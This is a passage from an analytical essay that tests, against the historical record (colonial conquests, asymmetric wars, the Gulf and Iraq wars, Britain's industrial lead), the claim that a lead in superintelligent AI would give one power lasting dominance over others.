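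Britain twice invaded Afghanistan successfully but did not gain lasting control of its government. In 1839 a British and Indian army put a ruler chosen by Britain on the throne in Kabul. A rising drove the garrison out in January 1842, and nearly all of the 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians who retreated were captured or died from Afghan attacks and the cold. A second invasion, from 1878 to 1880, gave Britain control of Afghan foreign policy but not of the country's government, and the Afghans regained control of their foreign policy in 1919.

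### Better rifles or local allies

MacDonald uses Adwa as evidence against what he calls the "military superiority thesis", the view that Europeans conquered because they had better arms and organisation. He argues that the gap was smaller than it looks because colonial armies were far from home, the best regiments and equipment stayed in Europe, and local people knew the ground. The thesis also implies that Europeans would succeed everywhere, so it cannot explain why some conquests were easy and others ruinous.

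MacDonald argues that conquest was easiest where the invaders already had close ties with some local leaders and those leaders had few ties with one another. The invaders could then find reliable collaborators, who supplied soldiers, money and information, while the local leaders struggled to organise a joint defence. He tested this on British campaigns in India (1798 to 1805), southern Africa (1842 to 1854) and Nigeria (1884 to 1897), using British archives. Omdurman fits the pattern in one respect, since about two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. Similarly, most of the besiegers at Tenochtitlan were Tlaxcaltecs and other local allies.

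The reviewers accepted that allies mattered but argued that rifles did too. Peter Liberman pointed out that nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 came in the 1880s and 1890s, just after rifles improved and before the better ones had spread. He found it hard to imagine social ties changing in so many societies at once. He also thought that Adwa supported the thesis MacDonald was attacking, because Menelik had so many modern rifles. Michael Neiberg cited the Opium Wars, which Britain won largely through better technology and organisation, with few Chinese collaborators. He also noted that Britain lost its American colonies despite having many supporters there.

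Liberman's point about timing is strong evidence that weapons determined how fast conquest proceeded. MacDonald's cases are better evidence about why one campaign cost so much more than another. As Neiberg said, the two explanations are compatible. Together they imply that a lead in weapons gave an invader the most control where it could also recruit a large part of the other side.

A comparison across countries also suggests that the size of the gap mattered. In *Who Was Colonized and When?* (2016), the economists Arhan Ertan, Martin Fiszbein and Louis Putterman studied which countries outside Europe became colonies and how early. Societies that were more developed before Europeans arrived were less likely to lose their independence. Distance from Europe and disease also played a part.

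### How often the stronger side won

The best-known count of unequal wars is in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counted only the wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. By this measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965. He scored stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

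The stronger side won about 70% of these wars, but its share of wins fell in every half-century. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013) reprints a table from Arreguín-Toft's later book that shows this decline. The last column comes from his article, which uses a slightly shorter list of wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Fought with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
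| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

He explained the decline by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy or opposite kinds. Direct strategies try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones try to break the enemy's will. Guerrilla war is indirect, and so is an attacker's deliberate use of violence against civilians, which he called barbarism. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite kinds, such as tanks against guerrillas, the weaker side won 63% of the time. These wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, and he argued that long wars wear down the stronger side's willingness to go on.

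This appears to explain only part of the trend. If the stronger side had won 76% of wars with matching strategies and 37% of the rest throughout the period, the change in the mix since 1800 would have lowered its success rate from about 74% to about 67%. The actual fall was from 88% to 49%, so the stronger side must also have become less successful within each type of war, for some other reason.

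His measure of strength also leaves out technology. A country with a huge population and an obsolete army counts as strong, so the table shows how often much bigger powers won, which is only a rough guide to how often more advanced ones did.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) is more directly about technology. It covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, at least 100 casualties on each side, and rebels who fought mainly as guerrillas. Great powers won nearly 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other governments' win rate fell from 80% to 33%.

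They attribute the decline mainly to machines. Until the First World War, armies took most of their food and fodder from the people around them. Soldiers who did this every day learned who held power locally, who hated whom, and who might inform. Armies with trucks and tanks bring their supplies from home, live in large bases and have fewer infantry, so they know much less about the population. They struggle to tell guerrillas from civilians, and when they punish the wrong people, they drive others to join the rebels.

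To test this, Lyall and Wilson compared armies by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Between 1918 and 2005, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut the expected chance of victory by about half, other factors being equal, with a wide margin of error from 7% to 89%. They also found that a country's share of the world's military and economic power was associated with winning before the First World War but had no clear effect afterwards.

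Later work has made the mechanism less certain. In *Rage and the Machines?*, Mehrl (2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, although mechanised armies should kill more civilians if they hit them because they lack information. Van Wie and his co-author, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, concluded from studies of American and British units in Iraq that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how many vehicles they have.

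### Why conquest stopped working

At least five other explanations compete with Lyall and Wilson's. The simplest is that modern weapons spread. Headrick notes that by the early twentieth century non-Western peoples had begun to acquire these weapons and learn the tactics that went with them. Aircraft gave the industrial powers a new advantage between the wars, but after 1945 France, the Soviet Union and the United States all lost on the ground to insurgents despite dominating the air. Foreign governments also began to arm rebels and shelter them across borders. In Lyall and Wilson's data, the government's chance of winning after 1918 was 87% lower when rebels had both foreign weapons and a refuge abroad, the largest effect for that period.

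Nationalism may have made foreign rule harder to impose. Mass schooling and the idea of self-determination gave a reason to fight for a country to people who had once identified mainly with a village or a dynasty. The data support this fairly well, since being a foreign occupier had no detectable effect on the chance of victory before 1918 but lowered it by 59% afterwards.

Other scholars point to the stronger side's lack of commitment. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have little at stake, while their opponents are fighting to survive. As a big nation's war drags on, its voters or its elites lose patience. The United States left Vietnam much as this theory predicts, while it was still able to fight. Arreguín-Toft objected that the stakes were just as unequal in the nineteenth century, when the strong usually won. Mack's theory explains how a great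 power gives up, but does not by itself explain why great powers did so more often after 1945.

Gil Merom applies the argument to democracies, whose voters may refuse to accept the casualties and brutality of such wars. Lyall and Wilson found little evidence of this over the whole period they studied, and only some after 1945.

Brutality may have been part of the earlier success. Russia subdued the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling the forests from which they fought. Britain beat the Boers of South Africa partly by putting their families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. MacDonald, who assembled a list of 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, argues in *Civilized Barbarism* that colonial powers had particular incentives to harm civilians. But the French army used torture and mass resettlement in Algeria in the 1950s, and the Soviet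 war in Afghanistan killed around a million people, and both countries still lost. Russia did regain control of Chechnya after 1999 by flattening its capital and then handing power to a Chechen clan that had changed sides.

All of these changes happened at about the same time, so no statistical test separates them cleanly. But the fall was similar for governments that were not great powers, and many of them were fighting rebels in their own country, so neither distant voters nor hatred of foreigners can fully explain it. Better-armed rebels with foreign support, and armies cut off from the population, would affect both kinds of government.

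The meaning of success also changed. In 1898 Britain could annex what it had conquered and appoint a governor. Since 1945 few governments have been willing to do this openly, and a power that overthrows a hostile regime usually wants to leave behind a friendly one that can run itself. It then depends on a local government that may be weak, corrupt or hated, as the United States did in South Vietnam. In terms of the five steps, both the chance of turning victory into lasting rule and the stronger side's willingness to try have fallen.

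Insurgents have not always won. Britain defeated the communists in Malaya, and the American-backed government of El Salvador outlasted its rebels, but each war took twelve years. The Salvadoran government never defeated the rebels militarily and had to settle with them, despite American help that Army Times' *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) puts at more than $4 billion.

### The Gulf War

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition spent more than five months moving troops to Saudi Arabia, bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks, and then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground war of 100 hours.

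Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness puts the coalition's Gulf War losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Only about half of the 292 died in combat. The Iraqi death toll is very uncertain. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency guessed 100,000 and warned that the figure could be off by half or more, while John Heidenrich, a former analyst there, later argued that it might be as low as 1,500. Even at 1,500, about ten Iraqi soldiers died for each coalition soldier killed in combat.

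In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle disputed the common view that precision weapons had transformed war. The coalition suffered under one death per 3,000 soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in 1967. Biddle argued that American technology alone could not explain this, because units with much older equipment also lost very few people, including the US Marines, who fought mostly in M60 tanks of 1960s design. Superior numbers could not explain it either, he said, since some of the most one-sided fights were between forces of similar size. In the battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, one American cavalry troop destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing a soldier.

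Biddle argued that skill and technology each increased the effect of the other. The Iraqis at 73 Easting had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in properly. The piles showed the Americans where the tanks were and hardly slowed American shells. The Iraqis also had no outposts far enough forward to warn them of the attack. American crews with thermal sights, which detect heat, could see through the blowing sand and fire before the Iraqis knew they were there. Biddle drew on computer simulations of the battle, in which either different equipment or better Iraqi tactics sharply increased American losses.

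If Biddle is right, the same weapons would have done less against a competent army. The war is therefore limited evidence about the effect of a technological lead, because it combined a lead in equipment with a separate lead in training. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed security officials for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and the interviews led them to a similar worry about AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces absorb it.

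### Iraq and Afghanistan

The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February 1991 with Saddam Hussein still in power. Its aim had been to free Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush did not want to occupy Iraq. Within weeks Saddam's remaining troops had crushed uprisings by Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north, and he ruled for another twelve years.

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq with a smaller force and an even larger technical advantage. Baghdad fell in three weeks, and fewer than 200 of their soldiers had died by the start of May. An insurgency followed, and almost 4,500 Americans had died in Iraq by the time the last troops left in December 2011. Three years later the Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of the insurgency, held about a third of the country, and American forces returned to fight it.

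MacDonald blames the failure on missing social ties. The United States disbanded the Iraqi army, barred members of the former ruling party from government jobs and relied on exiles who had lost touch with the country. When it began paying Sunni tribal leaders to fight on its side in 2006, violence fell. Liberman replied that the calm might not have lasted, since the Shia-led government could wait for the Americans to leave and then turn on the Sunnis.

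The occupiers were also short of troops. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people that meant 500,000, and the United States had about 150,000 there. Better technology had allowed a much smaller army to win the invasion, but patrolling a city still took about as many people as before.

In the autumn of 2001, a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, backed by aircraft, joined Afghan militias already fighting the Taliban government, which fell in about two months. In his 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft contrasted this quick American victory with the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan in the 1980s, according to the Belfer Center's *How the Weak Win Wars*. But the Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and fought for almost twenty years. They entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, before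 the last American soldiers had left. That year, Army Times put the cost of the whole war on terror at $6 trillion and rising.

How often strong states win therefore depends on when the outcome is judged. A list that ended in 2005 would have counted Afghanistan as a win, but the war is now a clear loss. British rule in Sudan lasted 58 years after Omdurman, long enough to count clearly as control.

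### Unequal wars in 2025 and 2026

Overwhelming air superiority did not bring decisive control in two recent wars either. From March to May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, to stop their attacks on shipping. The campaign ended in a truce covering American ships, but in July the Houthis sank two merchant vessels. In Gaza, Israel fought Hamas for two years before a ceasefire began in October 2025. The Israeli army then held about half of the territory, and armed Hamas men soon reappeared in the other half.

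In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days without losing a crewed aircraft there, and the United States joined in by striking three nuclear sites. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's clerics chose his son to succeed him. Killing Khamenei did not give the attackers control of the Iranian state, whereas Pizarro had gained control of the Inca state by capturing Atahualpa.

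The stronger side has done better in Venezuela. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. His vice-president took over with the army and ministries intact, and the United States began to press her for concessions, particularly over oil. This resembles Spain's early rule through native lords more than an occupation. It may give the United States much of what it wants with little fighting or expense, but it depends on a Venezuelan government that could change course once the threat recedes.

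### The Gulf War as a model of an AI lead

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a lead in superintelligence could do. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, yet the technical difference was "utterly and completely decisive", even without "godlike" weapons. He argues that if superintelligent AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

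The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that, in battle, a lead of a few decades can make a large army nearly useless and let the leader win with very few casualties. Biddle's work weakens this evidence somewhat, because part of the coalition's lead was in skill rather than technology. Iraq was also fighting in open desert without allies, and it gave the coalition months to prepare. A rival that expected to face a superintelligence would have strong reason to act sooner.

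The example is much weaker as evidence about domination. Aschenbrenner writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and the coalition did not have that over Iraq. It overwhelmingly defeated Iraq's army, which is the first step toward dominance, but then chose not to take the country. When the United States did take Iraq twelve years later, with a bigger lead over the same opponent, it could not turn the victory into lasting rule.

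After 1991 the coalition gained a partial veto over Iraq's weapons. United Nations inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's chemical arms and dismantled its nuclear programme, American and British aircraft patrolled much of its airspace, and sanctions kept its army weak. American investigators found after 2003 that Iraq had never rebuilt those programmes. In Bostrom's terms, the coalition could largely prevent threats to its supremacy, though it could not run the country. That might satisfy someone who wanted only to keep rivals from building a dangerous technology. But maintaining the veto took twelve years of patrols against a country with no nuclear weapons and few allies, and it became harder after Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998.

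Aschenbrenner's argument for lasting rule rests on future technology rather than the Gulf War. He expects that millions of robotic police, mass surveillance and AI able to detect lies could let a dictator suppress any revolt. These technologies could address the reasons occupations have failed since 1945. Robots could make up for a shortage of soldiers, their losses would not turn voters against a war, and surveillance might supply the information that Lyall and Wilson think mechanised armies lack. A leader with all of these might hold a conquered country at least as firmly as Britain held Sudan.

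History gives some reason to doubt that superior weapons can secure permanent control. Headrick describes how industrial powers turned to aircraft when they were losing their advantage on the ground, and how insurgents still beat them after learning to fight from forests, mountains and cities. The armoured vehicles that won conventional battles may have made occupations harder. But none of these earlier machines could patrol a street, recognise a face or speak the local language, so their record is only weak evidence about machines that could. The case for permanent control has to rest on what such machines could do, and the 100-hour ground war against Iraq in 1991 offers no evidence about that.

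## Britain's industrial lead and how it was lost

Superior weapons won wars against much poorer countries, but the short argument about AI also covers rivals that are almost as rich and well armed as the leader. Nineteenth-century Britain is probably the best test of that case. It industrialised first and for several decades was far ahead of every other great power in manufacturing and at sea. It beat China and came to rule nearly a quarter of the world's people. But it never dominated France, Russia, Prussia or the United States, and by 1913 the German and American economies were larger than its own.

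### The size of the lead

In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated countries' shares of world output over two thousand years. Paul Bairoch made similar estimates for manufacturing, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reprints some of them.

| Share of world total (%) | Britain | United States | Germany | China | India |
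|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Output, 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Output, 1870 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| Output, 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Manufacturing, 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| Manufacturing, 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Manufacturing, 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| Manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
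| Manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

The early figures are rough. Maddison warned that his estimates for the years before 1820 involve more conjecture. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* that Bairoch gave his 1800 figures for European countries a margin of error of 25 to 30%. But Britain's share of manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, which is too large an increase for errors of that size to explain.

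Britain's lead was mostly in output per person. In 1870, by Maddison's estimates, the average Briton produced 3.6 times the world average and 1.7 times as much as the average German. But there were only 31 million Britons, so Britain's total output was about 40% larger than that of France or Germany. France, Germany and Russia together produced more than twice as much as Britain. Britain accounted for 9% of world output, so its productivity would have had to rise tenfold to match the rest of the world combined, even if output elsewhere had not grown.

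The date at which Britain lost its lead depends on the measure.

| Measure | United States passed Britain | Germany passed Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | About 1870 | Shortly before 1913 |
| Total manufacturing | Between 1880 and 1900 | Between 1900 and 1913 |
| Output per person | Between 1870 and 1900 | Not before 1914 |
| Manufacturing per person | Between 1900 and 1913 | Not before 1914 |

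In 1913, by Bairoch's estimates, Britain made 13.6% of the world's manufactures, Germany 14.8% and the United States 32%. In a different series, which Fordham University reproduces, Germany's share was 17.7% and Britain's 14%.

Economic historians disagree most about output per person in Britain and America. In the figures Ding uses, Britain's was still about 15% higher in the 1870s, and the United States took a clear lead only around 1900. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* describes a revised series in which the two countries were level until about 1870, after which America pulled ahead. Jutta Bolt, who works on updating Maddison's figures, tested several methods and concluded that his original 1990 benchmark was still the most plausible.

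Britain did not become poorer as it fell behind. Its output per person rose by more than half between 1870 and 1913.

### What the lead bought

After 1815 no single navy could challenge Britain's. From 1889 the government's declared policy was to have as many battleships as the next two navies combined. Sea power let Britain protect its trade, choose where to land troops and cut its rivals off from their colonies.

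By 1913 the British Empire was the largest in the world, with more than 400 million people. Britain's industrial lead explains only part of this. Britain had made itself the dominant power in India by 1818, and Ding's evidence suggests that British productivity did not pull clearly ahead of its rivals' until after 1815. Britain therefore gained control of India, the empire's most populous territory, mostly before it had the lead, although steamships, railways and the telegraph later made India easier to hold.

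China is a clearer case. In 1820 its economy was six times as large as Britain's, but Britain won the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and took Hong Kong, an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars and the right to trade in five ports. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France captured Beijing. The treaties capped China's import duties at about 5%, and from 1863 a British subject, Robert Hart, ran the customs service that collected them. Britain thus had a say in how China taxed its trade, which is one of the powers Bostrom attributes to a singleton. But Hart worked for the Chinese government, and the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912. Britain had gained commercial privileges and a small colony, which fell well short of local control.

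Britain could force its terms on China but not on European powers such as Prussia, though its industrial lead was about the same size in both cases. Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per person, which Macmillan reprints, set Britain in 1900 at 100. On that scale, Britain stood at 25 and China at 6 in 1830, and Britain stood at 64 and Germany at 15 in 1860, so Britain was about four times ahead each time.

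Britain's industrial lead never became a comparable military lead over other European states, because even those well behind it in cotton and iron could make or buy the best arms. Prussia adopted a breech-loading rifle in 1841, about 25 years before Britain did. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain had to build its own in response.

### Why Britain did not dominate its rivals

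Britain had a small army for a great power. In 1880 it had about 367,000 soldiers and sailors, while France had 543,000 and Russia 791,000. After the Indian rebellion of 1857 it kept more than 60,000 of its soldiers in India. Its navy could blockade a European port but could not occupy a capital hundreds of kilometres inland.

Despite its industrial lead, Britain had little power to settle disputes on the continent. It fought only one European great power between 1815 and 1914, in the Crimean War against Russia, and France supplied most of the troops. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to contend with more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year, Britain stayed out, and Denmark lost Schleswig and Holstein. Britain also took no part in the later wars that unified Germany.

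Britain had to take into account that the United States could invade Canada by land. In 1895 the American government demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain gave way. Over the next decade it withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the Americas, leaving the region to the United States.

The threat that other powers would ally against Britain also mattered, though mostly as a restraint. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, argued in 1907 that a country supreme at sea would unite the world against it unless its policy suited other countries' interests. He thought Britain had avoided this through free trade and support for the independence of small states. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson later found that over five centuries European states often allied against the strongest land power but rarely against the leading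 sea power. Britain apparently escaped a hostile coalition because it was not trying to conquer Europe. If it had built an army for that purpose, the other powers would have had the same reason to ally against it as they had against Napoleon.

Empire also used up resources that Britain might have used against its rivals. The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback calculated that British taxpayers paid for most of the empire's defence, while the self-governing colonies paid very little. The war against the Boers took nearly 450,000 troops in all. But Britain could bear the burden, because defence took only about 2 to 3% of national income for most of the nineteenth century.

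That low figure suggests that Britain could have tried harder to turn its lead into control, but its governments mostly wanted customers. Parliament abolished the tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and soon after opened British trade to foreign ships. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in 1953 that Victorian governments preferred to rely on influence and annexed territory mainly where influence failed. British investors also put enormous sums into foreign railways, including those of the United States, and so helped finance the economy that was overtaking Britain's.

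Britain's restraint therefore makes the case harder to interpret. A more ambitious government might have dominated more of the world outside Europe. But in Europe it would have faced several states with larger armies, similar weapons and a combined output more than twice Britain's. Britain failed there mainly at the first step from lead to control, because its lead was never large enough to win a war against the other great powers together.

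### The bans on emigration and machinery exports

Parliament tried for more than a century to keep British technology at home. From 1718 it punished anyone who recruited British artisans for work abroad, and an artisan who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his nationality. In 1774 it forbade the export of machines for making cotton and linen, and in 1781 it extended the ban to drawings and models of them. It passed similar bans on ironworking tools in 1785.

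Foreigners got the machines anyway. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton, in 1769. In the early 1780s the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann obtained its design and built a spinning mill near Düsseldorf, which he named Cromford after the village where Arkwright had his mill.

Samuel Slater was apprenticed to one of Arkwright's partners in Derbyshire. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for America without telling anyone his trade or carrying any drawings. Within about a year he had rebuilt Arkwright's machines from memory in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, for two merchants who had been struggling with poor copies. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom, and had a working version in Massachusetts by 1814.

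British mechanics set up workshops on the continent. In 1799 William Cockerill, from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John founded a works at Seraing, near Liège, that made steam engines and later locomotives for customers across Europe. John is said to have boasted that new English inventions reached him within ten days.

The bans also hurt British engineering firms, which wanted to sell their machines abroad, though many cotton manufacturers wanted the bans kept. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, allowed licensed exports of some machinery from 1825, and removed the last restrictions in 1843. By mid-century, Ding writes, British engineers were helping French and Swiss firms develop their own steam technology.

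Germany had a copy of the water frame about fifteen years after Arkwright's patent, and the United States had one after 21 years. For part of that time nobody in either country was trying very hard to copy it, so British law probably delayed them by less than the full fifteen or 21 years. A ban on exporting drawings could do little to stop mechanics from rebuilding machines from memory.

### How long the followers took to catch up

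Copying a machine was much quicker than catching up with the economy that had produced it. Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person lets us measure Britain's clock-time lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. The table shows when each country reached Britain's level of 1830, 1860 or 1880. The years are approximate because they assume steady growth between Bairoch's dates.

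| British level | Belgium | United States | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 1854 (24 years later) | 1865 (35) | 1872 (42) | 1880 (50) |
| 1860 | 1903 (43) | 1897 (37) | After 1913 (over 53) | 1905 (45) |
| 1880 | 1913 (33) | 1904 (24) | After 1913 (over 33) | Just after 1913 (over 33) |

Britain's industrial lead over Germany was about half a century in 1830 and still more than three decades in 1880. Britain had plenty of time to use this lead, but by 1880 Germany already had a better army despite its less advanced industry.

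The gap then closed quickly. According to University of Toronto figures, Britain's industrial output roughly doubled between the early 1870s and the late 1900s, while Germany's more than quadrupled and America's rose more than fivefold. In manufacturing alone, Germany may have been close to Britain for longer than Bairoch's index implies. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* found broadly similar output per worker in the two countries from 1871 to 1938. Bairoch's index divides manufacturing output by the whole population, so it also depends on what share of people worked in factories.

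### Monopoly profits or wide use

Economic leadership passed to the United States even though several other countries had the same inventions. The standard explanation among international relations scholars draws on the economist Walt Rostow's idea of leading sectors, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. A country becomes the leading economy by dominating innovation in these industries and earning monopoly profits from selling the new products abroad. As other countries learn to make the products, the profits shrink, and leadership passes to whichever country dominates the next set of industries. On this account, cotton and iron made Britain rich, and chemicals and electrical goods later made Germany its rival.

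Ding argues that the important difference between countries is how widely they use general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little by replacing one steam engine with one electric motor, and the large gains came only when engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory to suit. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not greatly raise American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

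Such changes need many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different workplaces. Ding therefore expects leadership to go to the country that trains these engineers and connects them with industry, which may not be the country with the best inventors.

He tests the two theories against the timing, source and breadth of growth. British cotton grew fastest soon after the inventions of the 1760s, and its growth was slowing from the 1780s. But industrial growth as a whole sped up after 1815, from about 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825. Cotton accounted for 43% of the increase in British exports between 1800 and 1860, but only 8% of the increase in national income. These figures make it hard to believe that monopoly profits from cotton explain Britain's rise.

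Iron fits Ding's theory better. In 1784 Henry Cort patented the puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were only 2% of Britain's manufactured exports by 1814 to 1816, so foreign sales cannot have mattered much. Cheap iron instead went into machinery across many British industries, with the help of machine tools that remained crude until about 1815. France was the world's centre of science and produced many important inventions, but it had fewer people who could build and repair iron machines. Two French visitors to Britain in 1786 marvelled that almost everything, including the driving wheels, was made of cast iron, and called ironworking the trade in which France was most deficient.

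In the late nineteenth century the United States took over Britain's role as industrial leader. Ding said in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022) that Britain, France and Germany all made sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used them in more industries, to make standard parts that workers could assemble without filing each one to fit. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany trained many but gave them too much theory and too little contact with factories. In the United States, land grants under the Morrill Act of 1862 helped raise the number of universities from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades.

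Germany fits the older theory poorly. By 1914 it made 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, but neither its output per hour nor its output per person reached Britain's before the war. By one measure, American labour productivity rose from 90% of the British level around 1870 to 118% around 1910, while Germany's rose only from 60% to 76%.

Japan came close to repeating Germany's experience a century later. It led in consumer electronics and memory chips but used computers less widely than the United States did, and it did not overtake the American economy. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book Ding based on his thesis. If so, Japan's failure is weak evidence for or against either theory.

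In the same reviews, Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly want to know beforehand which training systems will work, rather than inferring it from who succeeded. Because there have been only three industrial revolutions, it is hard to rule out that Ding's categories fit these cases especially well.

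Population, which Ding's theory is not meant to cover, also explains much of how Britain lost its lead. In 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times the size of Britain's, by Maddison's figures. The United States had 2.1 times as many people, and each produced only about 8% more. Germany passed Britain in total output while its people still produced about a quarter less each. Superior use of machine tools may explain why Americans became slightly more productive than Britons, but the much larger gap in total output came mainly from population.

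Wei and Solingen also ask whether technology is enough to make a country dominant, since not every country that uses it best becomes a hegemon. The British case suggests that it is not, and so does the American one. In 1913 the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactures, but it had only about 164,000 soldiers and sailors and exercised little power outside its own hemisphere.

Ding expects AI to spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies, and in the 2022 interview he suggested that its effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear. Many people now think that forecast is too slow. Wei and Solingen raise the main reason to doubt it, which is that AI may replace workers quickly and help to spread itself, so it might need fewer of the trained people whose scarcity held back the countries that followed Britain.

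### Countries that fell further behind

The followers in the table were all in western Europe or North America. Elsewhere the British lead widened. By Maddison's estimates, the average Briton produced 3.2 times as much as the average Indian in 1820 and 7.3 times as much in 1913. Compared with Africa, the ratio rose from 4.1 to 7.7 over the same period and reached 13.5 by 2001. Britain's lead over the rest of western Europe hardly changed between 1820 and 1913. In Bairoch's index, manufacturing per person fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India between 1750 and 1913, as factory-made cloth replaced the work of hand spinners and weavers.

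Economic historians call this widening gap between industrial countries and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asked whether AI might cause a second one.

Industry spread unevenly partly because of differences in institutions. Tilly's *Industrialization as an Historical Process* links industry's early arrival in north-western Europe to international trade and market-friendly reforms. The reforms came as more rural households made goods for distant markets. Eastern Europe lacked these reforms and industrialised later.

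Access to the same machinery did not make workers equally productive. By the 1850s mill owners in Bombay could order spinning machinery from Lancashire, and British firms supplied much the same equipment worldwide. Yet the economic historian Gregory Clark found that around 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India or China. Higher wages gave New England mills more reason to economise on labour, but Clark doubted that wages, management or training could explain most of the difference.

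British rule made it harder for India to catch up. The United States and Germany, whose trade policy Britain did not control, protected their new industries with tariffs. India's colonial government instead removed its remaining duties on imported cotton cloth in 1882, under pressure from Lancashire manufacturers. When it brought duties back in the 1890s to raise revenue, it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that they would gain no advantage.

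## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For a little over four years, the United States had a weapon that the other great powers could not make or buy, an advantage Britain's industrial lead never gave it. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In between, only the United States could wreck a city with a single aircraft, and it also produced more than a quarter of the world's output. If any state in modern history had a chance at world dominance, it was probably this one. Whether the chance was real depends on how many bombs there were, what they could have done, and whether anyone was willing to use them.

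### The bombs and the bombers

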